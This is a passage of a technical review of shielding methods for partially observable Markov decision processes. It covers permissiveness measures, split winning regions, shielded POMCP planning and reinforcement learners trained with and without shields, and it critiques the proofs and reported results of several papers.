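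If one observation of Rocks(6) accounts for 2⁸⁶ supports, the other 73 observations barely affect the total. A region that contained none of their supports would still have a size of 7.7 × 10²⁵ after rounding.

A better-informed agent can even have a smaller region, as in the two versions of Intercept, which differ only in how far the robot sees. A robot that sees up to two cells away can copy any policy of one that sees only one cell away, so it can win from every situation where the other can. Yet its final region has 29,000 supports, against 92,000 for the other, because fewer states look alike to it and so there are fewer possible supports.

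### What a missing support costs

In the two-room example, the shield for the region containing only {L} and {goal} blocks the safe action "look" at {L} because the region does not include {FL}.

We can calculate how much the missing support reduces permissiveness for an agent that knows it starts in L. The agent picks at random among the allowed actions until it reaches the goal. We add up the allowed actions over all steps and divide by the total number of available actions, three per step.

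| Region | Supports | Allowed at {L} | Allowed share of all actions on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L}, {goal} | 2 | left | 33% |
| {L}, {FL}, {goal} | 3 | look, left | 73% |
| all six winning supports | 6 | look, left | 73% |

With {FL} in the region, the agent takes 2.5 steps on average, two at {L} and half a step at {FL}, and 5.5 of its 7.5 available actions are allowed. Adding {FL} more than doubles the permissiveness. The next three supports double the size of the region but leave these averages unchanged, because an agent that starts at {L} never reaches {L, R}, {R} or {FR}.

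Adding supports to the region never reduces the agent's freedom, but the table shows that we can't tell from the region's size how much freedom the agent gains.

### Is the final region the maximal one?

Junges and colleagues report that the final regions of the incremental method match the maximal ones on their test problems. This claim needs an exact check because the method can stop too early. Decision diagrams can provide that check only for Rocks(4), Refuel(6, 8) and Obstacle(6), which are among the smallest models in the comparison.

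Even there, the check is a little weaker than it seems, because the method with decision diagrams can leave out winning supports when the goal has the same observation as another state. This cannot happen in Obstacle, where the exit has its own observation. The incremental region then contains only winning supports and the decision-diagram region contains all of them, so if the two are equal, both are maximal. The same argument works for Rocks(4) and Refuel(6, 8) if the agent can recognise the goal.

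For other problems, the region sizes give some indirect evidence of how complete the regions are. In Rocks(6) and both versions of Avoid, the final region has as many supports as the whole model, up to rounding, so it can be missing only a tiny share of them. In Evade, at most about 5 to 10% of the supports are outside the region, and some of these must be losing. But the totals cannot be used to detect missing supports at observations that few states share, and the agent may meet these supports most often.

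Neither check applies to Refuel(7, 7), Obstacle(8) or either version of Intercept. The final region for each contains at most 0.13% of all supports, and the results don't show whether the rest are losing or the solver failed to find a policy for them. The regions are safe to use in either case.

### Counting allowed actions along the way

The freedom of a shielded agent depends on the supports it actually meets. A direct measure is the share of allowed actions along a run. If the agent has the supports U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ during the run and Act(U) is the set of actions available at U, the share is

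(|ν(U₁)| + … + |ν(Uₙ)|) / (|Act(U₁)| + … + |Act(Uₙ)|)

The preprint by Junges and colleagues shows the agent's freedom only in videos of an agent moving at random behind a shield. They report that the larger regions gave it more freedom. The 2021 conference version also measures this freedom with the formula above, averaged over 250 random runs for each shield, and compares the region at the first policy with the final one. This is much better evidence than the number of supports, although three things limit what the measure can show.

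The share of actions that a shield allows depends on the problem as well as on the shield. In the two-room example, an agent that starts at {L, R} with the largest shield of the maximal region has on average 10.5 allowed actions out of 16.5, or 64%. No valid shield for this problem allows more. On another problem, a share of 64% can mean that the region is too small. Telling these cases apart requires dividing by the share for the maximal region, which is known only where an exact method has finished.

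The agent also visits different supports behind each shield. Behind a narrow shield, it stays in the small region and never reaches the supports where the shield would allow no actions. It would be fairer to record the supports that the agent visits behind the larger shield and count the actions that the smaller shield allows at each, with zero for supports outside its region. In the two-room example, the region with only {L} and {goal} then allows 2 of 7.5 actions, or 27% instead of 33%. The gap could be far wider in a large grid, where a single policy covers one route out of many.

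The result also depends on the agent choosing the actions. A random agent lingers where a trained one would move on, so the same shield can look permissive in one test and strict in another. Junges and colleagues note that their random agent reached the goal only after many steps. A more permissive shield can even slow a random agent down. In the two rooms, a random agent starting from {L} reaches the goal in one step with the narrowest shield and in 2.5 steps on average with the widest.

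*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) uses similar measures for problems in which the agent sees the state and may take a limited risk. It reports the ratio of allowed choices and ranks only shields that reach the required level of safety. Its own shields were the most permissive in most cases, and the clearest exceptions were three tests with drones. It also plots how the ratio improves as the program spends more steps on building a shield in advance. For the incremental method, the growth of the region from 4.5 × 10⁹ to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ supports in Obstacle(8) doesn't show a designer when further rounds are no longer worthwhile, but the same plot with one point per round would.

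Scarbro and Mangal instead count failed and stuck runs. In their aircraft taxiing problem, a shield that tracks a single estimated belief got stuck less often than their own shield (15.5% of runs against 21.5%) but failed more often (35.5% against 25.5%). A shield can easily allow more actions if it may be less safe, so permissiveness and safety have to be reported together. Shields built from productive winning regions all have the same guarantee and never leave the agent stuck, so only the share of allowed actions can distinguish them.

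Scarbro and Mangal also give error margins. With 200 runs, their 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 28%. A comparison of permissiveness over a few hundred runs needs such intervals too, especially when two shields differ by only a few percentage points.

### How far the 2021 figures still apply

The running times are five years old, and a current solver on a current processor would give different ones. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2021) published their experiment files on Zenodo as *Experiments for 'Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs'*, so the same twelve problems can be run again. A rerun with more memory and a longer time limit would be most useful for the exact method, because each additional problem it finishes would also test whether the incremental regions are maximal.

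Later papers have mostly accepted the incremental method and built on it. For example, *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) runs it to completion and stores the winning region. A planner then checks each action it considers against the stored supports.

Later figures are not always comparable, even for problems with the same name. The 2021 Obstacle(8) grid has four observations, while the version Carr and colleagues described in 2025 has three, with four possible starting cells and five traps. Scarbro and Mangal use an Obstacle problem with 50 states instead of 65. Such differences change the number of supports, and whether the agent can win from the start depends on where the traps are.

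## Shields for larger models: splitting the problem and checking online

In the 2021 tests, the incremental algorithm came close to its 15-minute limit on grids only six or seven cells wide, so larger models need a different approach. One option is to split the model into parts and compute a winning region for each. Another is to combine a winning region with a planner that searches ahead from the agent's current situation at every step.

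### Cutting a grid into quadrants

Carr and colleagues (2025) divide the states among several parts. Each part also includes the outside states reachable from it in one action. These border states are absorbing, so an agent that enters one cannot leave. The incremental algorithm can then compute the winning regions of all parts in parallel.

The paper's example is the 8 × 8 Obstacle grid, cut into four quadrants of 4 × 4 cells. Each command moves the agent one or two cells, so the top-left quadrant needs border states from the two nearest columns of the top-right quadrant and the two nearest rows of the bottom-left one. The paper lists 37 states for a part, which matches a 6 × 6 grid plus one extra state. The same formula, (N/2 + 2)² + 1 for an N × N grid, gives the listed part size for all five Obstacle grids in the paper.

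A small cut in states removes most of the supports. The full grid has about 2⁵⁸ supports, while a part with 36 cells has at most 2³⁶, so the four parts together have about a million times fewer supports than the full grid.

### When the agent may be in two parts

Near a seam, the agent may not know which quadrant it is in. Suppose its support contains one cell in the top-left quadrant and one in the top-right. The program passes the first cell to the top-left shield and the second to the top-right shield, and the agent may take only the actions that both shields allow. The shield for a quadrant that contains none of the possible states has to allow every action, although the paper's formula doesn't mention this case.

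The program should track the support on the whole model and then split it among the parts. The paper also defines a separate tracker for each part and claims that their results always combine to give the full support. But a tracker that follows only its own part's transitions can't detect when the agent enters from another part. If it starts at the entrance in the first step and the agent arrives in the fifth, its support will contain the wrong cells.

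Carr and colleagues prove that the combined shield keeps the agent out of AVOID under these conditions:

- Every state belongs to at least one part.
- Every possible initial state of the full model is also an initial state of the parts that contain it.
- A forbidden state counts as forbidden in every part that contains it, including as a border state.

The proof is short. Each state the agent may be in belongs to some part whose model contains all of that state's successors, so that part's shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state.

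This proves that no allowed action leads into AVOID, but it doesn't prove that the agent always has an allowed action. Two examples worked out in this report show how the agent can be left without one.

In the first, a cell just beyond the seam has a trap within reach in every direction. The part before the seam treats this cell as a harmless endpoint, so that part's shield lets the agent enter. The next shield then blocks every action.

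The second example uses the lobby variant of the two rooms, in which the agent can wait but not look. One part contains the lobby and L, and the other contains R, the goal and the trap. The first part's shield lets the agent leave the lobby, because the agent can win from L by going left and R belongs to the other part. At {L, R}, the first shield allows "wait" and "left", while the second allows "wait" and "right", so the agent can only wait forever. If there is no "wait" action, it has no allowed action. A region computed on the full model excludes both {L, R} and the lobby.

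Each part has a winning policy from its own state, but no single policy wins from both. Splitting a model by feature, such as separating fuel from collisions as Carr and colleagues suggest, creates the same kind of conflict. A rover that is almost out of fuel may have to go west to a charging station while a patrol approaches from the west. The fuel shield then allows only "west", which the collision shield forbids.

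Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often such conflicts occur when a shield is split among several agents that can't communicate. They placed three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and had them choose randomly among their allowed actions. Without a shield, 96.9% of runs ended in a collision. With the more permissive of their two shields, there were no collisions, but the shield ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. This fell to 2.2% when the agents could see two cells away instead of one. The stricter shield never ran out of safe actions, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and at most 0.9% of its runs reached the targets.

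### Replacing the goal with exits

Most parts don't contain the goal, so computing their winning regions requires a substitute goal. Carr and colleagues use border states, but their text and algorithm differ on which ones count. In the text, a border state counts only if it leads to a part connected to the goal, whereas in the algorithm, every border state counts for a part without a goal.

The algorithm's version can allow a route that never ends. Suppose a one-way door leads into two quadrants connected only to each other. From either quadrant, the agent can always reach an exit into the other, so the algorithm counts both as winning. The shield then lets the agent through the door, and the agent moves between the two quadrants forever.

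The rule in the text excludes these quadrants because neither is connected to the goal. But the rule checks connections between whole parts, and a quadrant connected to the goal may still contain entrances from which the agent cannot reach the goal.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, the 2023 paper that combines winning regions with a planner, handles exits more carefully. Its example is a 6 × 6 grid with four rooms, in which a robot moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. The paper makes each room a part, with its outlets as absorbing states, and works backwards:

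1. Compute the region of the room that contains the goal.
2. For each neighbouring room, accept as goals only those outlets that lie in a region already computed.
3. Compute the neighbour's region and continue with its neighbours.
4. If a room gains new exits, compute its region again.

Every accepted exit leads to a region already known to be winning, so rooms can't count as winning only because they lead to one another. An agent may still wander back and forth, but it reaches the goal almost surely if it takes every allowed action with at least some fixed positive probability and each support lies within one room.

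Supports that span two rooms remain a problem. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* states as a lemma that the combined region is productive, but the lobby is a counterexample. The second part can win from {R}, so R becomes a goal of the first part. In the first part's model, an agent at {L, R} can go left, because this wins from L and changes nothing in R, where the agent has already finished. The algorithm therefore accepts {L, R}, which is losing in the full model. The proof fails because it follows a path in the model of one part, where the agent stops at the border, but in the full model the agent's next action moves it on.

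A designer can avoid this by splitting the model where the observation changes, for example at doors that the agent's sensors recognise. If no two parts share an observation, no support crosses a boundary. An exit should then count only if the whole support on arrival lies in the neighbouring part's winning region, because two entrances may each be winning when the support containing both is not. A grid of identical cells has no such place to split, so the program has to check the supports along the boundaries separately.

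### What a split costs in permissiveness

Some winning policies have to cross the boundary between two parts of the model and return. In a second grid from *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, the robot may be in the fourth cell of the top row, just inside the second room. If it moves east, it overshoots into an obstacle with probability 0.2; if it moves south, it hits another with probability 0.8. The robot can safely go back west into the first room and try again until it overshoots the fourth cell and lands in the fifth, from which it can continue to the goal.

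The split makes this policy impossible to find. The second room has no winning policy of its own from the fourth cell, so the program doesn't accept that cell as an exit from the first room. It also excludes the cells next to the door, because moving east from the first room may lead to the fourth cell. The cells on each side of the door can join the region only after those on the other side. The incremental algorithm fails on the states Y₁ and Y₂ for the same reason, but here the program would have found the policy without the split.

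The loss depends on where the model is split. Carr and colleagues chose the splits by hand and suggest automating this by looking for groups of states with few transitions between them. With fewer such transitions, fewer policies would depend on both sides of a split, but Carr and colleagues don't test the idea.

### What "two orders of magnitude" means

Carr and colleagues tested four of the grid worlds with a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. They cut Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants. In Evade and Intercept, they divided the positions of both the agent and its opponent into quadrants, which gives 16 parts. The table shows a selection of their results:

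| Problem | States, whole model | Time, whole model | States, one part | Time, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | over limit | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(10, 12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel(16, 18) | 4,609 | over limit | 1,235 | 860 s |
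| Evade(8, 2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade(16, 2) | not listed | over limit | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept(10, 1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept(16, 1) | 49,235 | over limit | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Splitting made the larger computations 4 to 11 times faster and solved several models that the undivided method could not. The paper claims to handle models "two orders of magnitude larger", but the sizes it lists don't match that claim. The largest model solved whole has 10,368 states, and the largest listed model solved in parts has 49,235, less than five times as many. The size of Evade(16, 2) isn't listed. If none of its 16 parts has more than 14,501 states, the whole has at most about 232,000, about 22 times as many as the largest model solved whole.

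The number of supports doesn't explain the claim either. Obstacle(20) has 144 more states than Obstacle(16), and nearly all of them give the same observation, so it has roughly 10⁴³ times as many supports.

For learning, Carr and colleagues compared agents with no shield, one shield for the whole model and a set of partial shields:

| | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
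|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Partial shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The partial shields were as safe as the single shield, but with them the agent reached its goal less often while learning and, in the small domains, needed slightly more data. The first row may not describe the same problems as the other rows. The 2022 study by Carr and colleagues reports the same two violation counts as averages over six domains, while the 2025 paper uses only four, so the baseline was probably copied.

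In domains too large for a single shield, agents with partial shields earned clearly more reward than unshielded ones. Training converged after about 2,000 episodes instead of 3,500 when episodes could also start in parts of the domain far from the usual starting cells. Starting there is easy in a simulator, but someone would have to carry a real robot to those places.

### A planner that consults the region

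*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* uses winning regions to restrict Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), a widely used planning algorithm. POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. At every step, it runs thousands of simulations. Each one draws a particle and simulates a possible future from there, choosing actions that have done well so far or that have rarely been tried. The agent then takes the action with the highest average return, receives an observation and plans again.

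The paper tests two ways to add a shield:

- **Before planning.** The program simulates each action from every particle and groups the resulting states by observation. If any group lies outside the winning region, it removes the action. The simulations then run without further checks.
- **During planning.** After each simulated step, the program adds the new state to the particles for that simulated history. If the enlarged set lies outside the region, it removes the action that led there, at whatever depth this happens.

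Suppose the robot in the four-room grid may be in the second or third cell of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving east could lead to the third, fourth or fifth cell, so both methods remove "east", but they treat later steps differently. A shield applied only before planning lets the simulations run through obstacles. The penalty is 5 points for hitting an obstacle and 1 for each step, so the planner prefers a shortcut through an obstacle if it saves more than five steps. The robot then heads for the obstacle, and the shield blocks the move into it.

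The experiments used 40,000 simulations per step and averaged ten runs. In the table, "before" and "during" refer to when the shield acts, and "split" means that the program computed the regions in parts.

| Problem | States | No shield: return (unsafe visits) | Whole, before | Whole, during | Split, before | Split, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 974 (1.9) | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
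| Refuel(6, 8) | 272 | 861 (20.4) | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel(9, 6) | 470 | 742 (40.0) | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel(12, 8) | 1,081 | −199 (192.1) | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample(6, 3) | 4,157 | 1,001 (0.7) | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocksample(8, 4) | 37,000 | 1,013 (0.5) | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample(9, 6) | 1.2 million | 1,008 (1.9) | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | −119 | 540 |

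No shielded run visited an unsafe state. Shielding during planning earned more than shielding before planning on every problem in the table, often by a wide margin. Reaching the target is worth 1,000 points, so a negative average suggests that the planner didn't steer most runs to the target, even though the region kept it reachable.

It is less clear how much splitting reduces reward. With shielding during planning, the planner earned less with split regions than with undivided ones on two Refuel problems and slightly more on Rocksample(6, 3), but the paper gives no error margins for its ten runs. On Rocksample(9, 6), the planner earned only about half as much with the better split shield as it did unshielded. The evidence that splitting makes larger models feasible is clearer than in the 2025 paper, because the split method handled a model about 30 times larger than one on which the undivided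 method had failed.

Planning with a shield took between one sixth and about two and a half times as long as planning without one, and never more than 1.5 seconds per step. Removing actions sometimes made the search faster. Most regions took only a few seconds to compute in advance.

The guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary shield because the particles may miss a possible state. If a state has a probability of one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 particles misses it about 90% of the time. Every subset of a winning support is winning, so missing a state can only make the check easier to pass, and the sample may pass when the full support would fail. The paper acknowledges this risk and relies on large samples. Tracking the exact support alongside the particles would remove the risk for the action the agent actually takes.

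### Later online methods

Later work criticises how these planners handle safety. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) objects that in shielded POMCP, forbidden actions still take part in planning and distort the result. This objection applies fully to a shield that acts only before planning. Shielding during planning removes most of the problem, but simulations that passed through an action before its removal still affect the averages unless the planner corrects them. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) argues that a single search should not handle both safety and reward, because safety often needs frequent decisions while performance benefits from looking far ahead. A region computed in advance already separates the two to some extent, since checking the next action takes only a lookup.

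A region computed in advance doesn't work when the obstacles move unpredictably. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes new regions at every step. A neural network predicts where nearby pedestrians will be over the next three steps, and recent prediction errors determine how large an area to avoid around each prediction. The program then works backwards from the third step and keeps the supports from which the robot can avoid all these areas.

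The tests used recorded movements of 35 to 200 pedestrians. The shielded robot kept a safe distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield. Shielding increased the time per planning step from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds and the trip time in the most crowded scene from 40 to 74 seconds. The guarantee applies only to the average share of time at a safe distance, which should be at least 95%. The regions also cover only three steps, so the robot may enter a gap that closes on the fourth.

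The probabilistic shield by Scarbro and Mangal also works online. It starts from a shield for an agent that sees its state, and at run time it maintains upper and lower bounds on the probability of each state. Updating each bound requires solving a small optimisation problem. This works for smaller models. A version based on sampling needs less computation and handles larger models, but without the same guarantee.

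Their shield evaluates each action using the states the agent may be in now and ignores what the agent will know afterwards. In the lobby without a "wait" action, an agent that sees its state can always win, so every action passes the check. If the agent is then equally likely to be in L or R, each exit is safe with probability 1/2, and a shield that requires a 95% probability of safety blocks every action.

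## What happens when learners train behind the shield

A single shield for the whole model is quick to compute on small grids, so researchers can test how learners behave with one. Carr and colleagues ran the main experiments in a 2022 study, published at the AAAI conference in 2023. They trained agents on the same problems with and without a shield, and also removed the shield partway through training to see whether the agents stayed safe.

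### Six grid worlds and five learners

The study uses one version of each of the six worlds from the 2021 comparison of running times:

| World | States | Time to compute the shield | Longest episode | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 331 | 19 s | 100 steps | +10 for a valuable rock, +10 for delivering it, −10 for a dangerous rock |
| Refuel | 270 | 6 s | 100 steps | +10 at the goal |
| Evade | 4,232 | 142 s | 350 steps | +10 at the goal |
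| Avoid | 5,976 | 167 s | 100 steps | +1,000 at the goal, −1,000 if caught, −1 per step |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 116 s | 100 steps | +1,000 for meeting the other agent, −1,000 if it escapes, −1 per step |
| Obstacle | 37 | 2 s | 100 steps | +1,000 at the exit, −1,000 in a trap, −1 per step |

The computing times equal those of the incremental algorithm in the 2021 comparison, so they were probably taken from it. No penalty for a violation is listed for Refuel or Evade. An agent that runs out of fuel only loses the chance to earn 10 points.

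The five learners are DQN, double DQN, PPO, REINFORCE and discrete SAC. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the other four for 100,000 steps. The shield masks blocked actions by setting their probability to zero. The networks are small; REINFORCE, for example, uses one hidden layer with 100 nodes. Carr and colleagues mostly kept their software library's default settings and did not tune them for each world.

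The model checker Storm supplied the model, the shield and the support tracker, so the shield's graph matched the environment exactly.

### What the tracker adds and what the shield adds

A shield needs a program that tracks the belief support, and a learner can use this support too. Carr and colleagues therefore trained agents in four settings. The agent trained with or without a shield, and it received either the raw observation alone or the tracked support as well.

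The support serves as the learner's memory. The REINFORCE network has none of its own, so with raw observations it can only learn a memoryless strategy. On the Obstacle grid, even two memory states are too few to win, so an unshielded REINFORCE learner cannot learn a winning policy without the support, no matter how long it trains.

The support also helped shielded learners. In Obstacle, shielded REINFORCE needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn from raw observations but learned quickly when it received the support.

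However, knowing the support doesn't stop a learner from taking risks. In one Obstacle run, the agent could have been in either of two columns. An unshielded DQN learner estimated a return of 784 for going south and 733 for going west. It went south twice and hit a trap. When the support contained only cells in the second column, the same learner estimated −456 for south and 499 for west, so it had learned that south was dangerous there. Carr and colleagues attribute the mistake to DQN's difficulty with uncertainty. But even with perfect estimates, a learner that maximises reward might go south if the second column is unlikely enough. A shield blocks the move whenever the dangerous cell is in the support.

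Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded learner in Obstacle the observation, the support and the list of actions that the shield would allow. A shielded learner with only the raw observation still did far better. The unshielded learner was free to ignore the list, and it first had to learn what the list meant.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the two contributions, because a shield also passes on information about the history. In the two-room example, suppose a memoryless learner gives "left" and "right" equal, high scores in the dark and "look" a very low one. Without a shield, it immediately picks an exit at random and falls into the trap half the time. The largest shield allows only "look" in the belief support {L, R}. After a flash and a step back into the dark, the shield allows "look" and the correct exit, and the learner almost always takes the exit. No memoryless strategy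 wins from {L, R} by itself, but the shield's tracker supplies the missing memory, so the learner reaches the goal in about four steps on average, as fast as any winning policy.

### Counting violations

Carr and colleagues counted violations for REINFORCE and averaged them over the six worlds. An episode can have at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
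|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, about 63% of the 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation. The shielded learner had no violations, which the proof predicts for an exact graph, so this result mainly confirms that the software works.

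The "after" column is hard to interpret because Carr and colleagues don't define it. If it covers another 5,000 episodes with the trained policy, the unshielded agent's 1,023 violations mean it still broke the rule in about 20% of them. The column can't refer to the regular evaluations, because ten episodes after every 100 training episodes make only about 500 in total, fewer than the number of violations. It might cover the last part of training, in which case the rate could be much higher than 20%. It is also unclear whether the agents still chose actions at random in these episodes.

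The ratios within the column don't depend on its definition, as long as every row covers the same number of episodes. Suddenly removing the shield led to about half as many violations as training without one, and fading it out led to about 0.5% as many. The table doesn't include error margins or show whether the learners received the support.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a different kind of shield, gives further evidence that unshielded learners can stay unsafe after they have learned the task. In one experiment, an unshielded PPO agent that had to avoid slipping into lava reached a reasonable reward, averaged over five runs, but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

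### Why blocking actions can speed up learning

In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random without a shield crashes after about 12 steps, and about 95% of its episodes end with a large negative reward. With the shield, a random agent cannot crash and reaches the exit in about 47 steps on average. The learner therefore receives the 1,000-point reward in most early episodes, rather than in at most one in 20.

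Shielded episodes last longer, so a learner with a fixed number of steps completes fewer of them. In 100,000 steps, a random agent completes about 2,100 shielded episodes or 8,300 unshielded ones. But at most about 400 of the unshielded episodes reach the exit, so the shielded agent still reaches it several times as often.

A reach-avoid shield also keeps the learner out of dead ends. Carr and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has three regions. Region A has no danger and no goal. Every path through region B leads to the goal. Region C also leads to the goal, but with a small chance of an accident. A learner that initially chooses at random enters B in only a third of its episodes. It may come to prefer C if the goal is closer there, and it may take a long time to learn that A has no path to the goal. The shield blocks the entrances to A and C, so every episode takes place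 in B. An avoid-only shield would leave A open.

Partial observability causes much of the difficulty. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six worlds, even without a shield.

Rewarding the agents for getting closer to the goal helped them learn faster in the first 1,000 episodes, but it could lower their final performance and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. The shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one for every type of input and reward compared.

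### Where the shield helps little or costs reward

A shield doesn't guide the agent towards the goal. In Evade, a random agent reaches the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, so even the shielded agent needs about 12 episodes, each up to 350 steps long, for every reward.

After training, the shielded agent in Evade did only slightly better than the unshielded one. The shield often blocks nothing there, and when it does block an action, the agent usually has an equally good alternative. The blocked actions would also rarely have caused a collision. The eightfold difference between the random agents is consistent with this, because small risks add up when an agent wanders. An agent that takes a 1% risk at every step survives 20 steps 82% of the time but 350 steps only 3% of the time. Training shortens the route, so the unshielded agent takes fewer risks.

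In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols can't reach. It lost one point per step until the episode ended after 100 steps, so its average reward was −100, while the best policy earns 991. A shield wouldn't prevent this, because an agent in the corner can still reach the goal later.

Carr and colleagues rescale the rewards in each world to between 0 and 1 before averaging them. The agent in the corner scores 0.45, although it never reaches the goal. A random agent in Obstacle that crashes almost immediately scores close to zero. Differences in the averaged scores therefore don't correspond directly to differences in how often the agents succeed.

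DQN and double DQN struggled to find the best policy in Intercept even with a shield. Carr and colleagues suspect that these learners had too little data. Another possible cause is their network, for which the appendix lists no activation function. If the network has none, its estimate of an action's value is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the input also has one entry for each possible state, each state adds a fixed amount to that estimate, so the network can't represent a state whose effect depends on which other states are possible.

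In Refuel, a shield can lower the reward if episodes are very short. The rover's movements are uncertain, and it can reach the goal safely only if they turn out favourably. The shield makes it turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise get too far from a charging station, so it may need several attempts. An unshielded agent can carry on and risk running out of fuel. In many cases it reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent never reached it in very short episodes. The difference disappeared as episodes became longer, because the shielded agent could try more often.

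This result also depends on the reward, because Refuel has no penalty for running out of fuel. If the penalty were 10 points, equal to the reward for reaching the goal, the gamble would be worthwhile only if it succeeded more than half the time. The unshielded agent does not satisfy the specification with or without this penalty.

### Switching the shield off

Carr and colleagues note that a designer may want to remove a shield after training because it is too conservative, for example when an AVOID state would be unfortunate but not dangerous. A neural network is also easier to analyse on its own than together with a shield. They trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes and then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

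The agents' 1,867 violations must all have happened in the 4,000 episodes after the sudden switch, so about 47% of those episodes ended in a violation, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. The switched agents also received more reward than these agents, because they had already learned how to reach the goal.

The two-room example suggests why the shielded learners hadn't also learned what to avoid. At {L, R}, the shield allows only "look", so the agent looks with probability one, whatever scores its network gives the three actions. REINFORCE adjusts the scores only when doing so would change the probability of the chosen action, so the agent learns nothing from these steps. If the three scores are still equal when the shield is removed, the agent takes an exit with probability 2/3 and falls into the trap on its first step with probability 1/3. Training in other situations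 may shift the scores, but nothing pushes them toward "look".

When the shield fades out gradually, the agent sometimes takes an action that the shield would have blocked. If this causes an accident with a penalty, the learner lowers the score of that action. The agent therefore learns to avoid accidents by having them, on average 27 per world. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot, where the shield is supposed to prevent such accidents.

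The 27 violations amount to about 0.7% of the last 4,000 episodes, but the shield was still active for part of that time. How much it contributed depends on how quickly p fell, which Carr and colleagues don't report.

Carr and colleagues' table shows a few safety violations for agents whose shield was gradually turned off and hundreds for agents whose shield was turned off suddenly. In the main text, they write that gradual deactivation "cannot prevent safety violations completely". Their abstract is less careful, saying that the agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting".

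The guarantee no longer holds once the program starts to fade out the shield. If the program applies the shield independently at each step with probability p = 99%, the shield is active at all 47 steps of a typical Obstacle episode only about 62% of the time. While the shield is off, an action can take the agent out of the winning region without causing an immediate accident. The shield then has no entry for the new support, so the program needs a separate rule for the next time it applies the shield.

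Once the shield is removed, safety depends on the agent's learned habits instead of a proof. The proof covers every policy and holds regardless of the exact transition probabilities, but the habits have been useful only under training conditions. If the agent in Obstacle begins to overshoot more often, its belief supports may stay the same while its usual route becomes riskier.

Tests can estimate how reliable a habit is, but the estimate may not be reassuring. If the five violations after fading occurred in 5,000 episodes, the rate is 0.1% per episode, and the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 episodes is about 63%. The five violations are also an average over six worlds, so one world could have had 30 and the others none.

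The learner still needs a model after the shield is removed. In the experiments that compare rewards after the shield is switched off, the learner receives the tracked support as input, which requires the model to compute, and Carr and colleagues note that the learner can't run without this input. Switching off the shield therefore saves only the lookup in the stored winning region.

In another experiment on Obstacle, the shield only guided exploration. With some probability, the agent picked a random action that the shield allowed. Otherwise, it followed its own policy unshielded. Carr and colleagues report that the effect was visible in the first 1,000 episodes. This agent explores more safely than one that picks among all actions, but its safety is not guaranteed.

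### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 experiments by Carr and colleagues with split shields used larger grids, but the agents still trained for only a few thousand episodes in worlds whose graph was known.

Scarbro and Mangal instead trained a DQN agent without a shield and added the support-based shield only afterwards, so their results show how well the shield works with a finished policy, not how it affects learning. The agent received its last ten observations and actions as input and trained for 300 to 500 episodes. It earned a small reward for every step it survived and 10 points for staying safe until the end, and lost 10 points for a failure. If the shield rejected the agent's choice, the program picked a random allowed action.

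The exact figures for the four test problems are:

| Problem | States | Observations | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | not computed | not computed | not computed |

These figures come from 200 runs per problem, with observation probabilities drawn at random from the estimated intervals. On Refuel, listing the reachable supports took too much computation. All the results are for shielded agents, so it is unclear whether the CartPole agent, which has to balance a pole, needed a shield.

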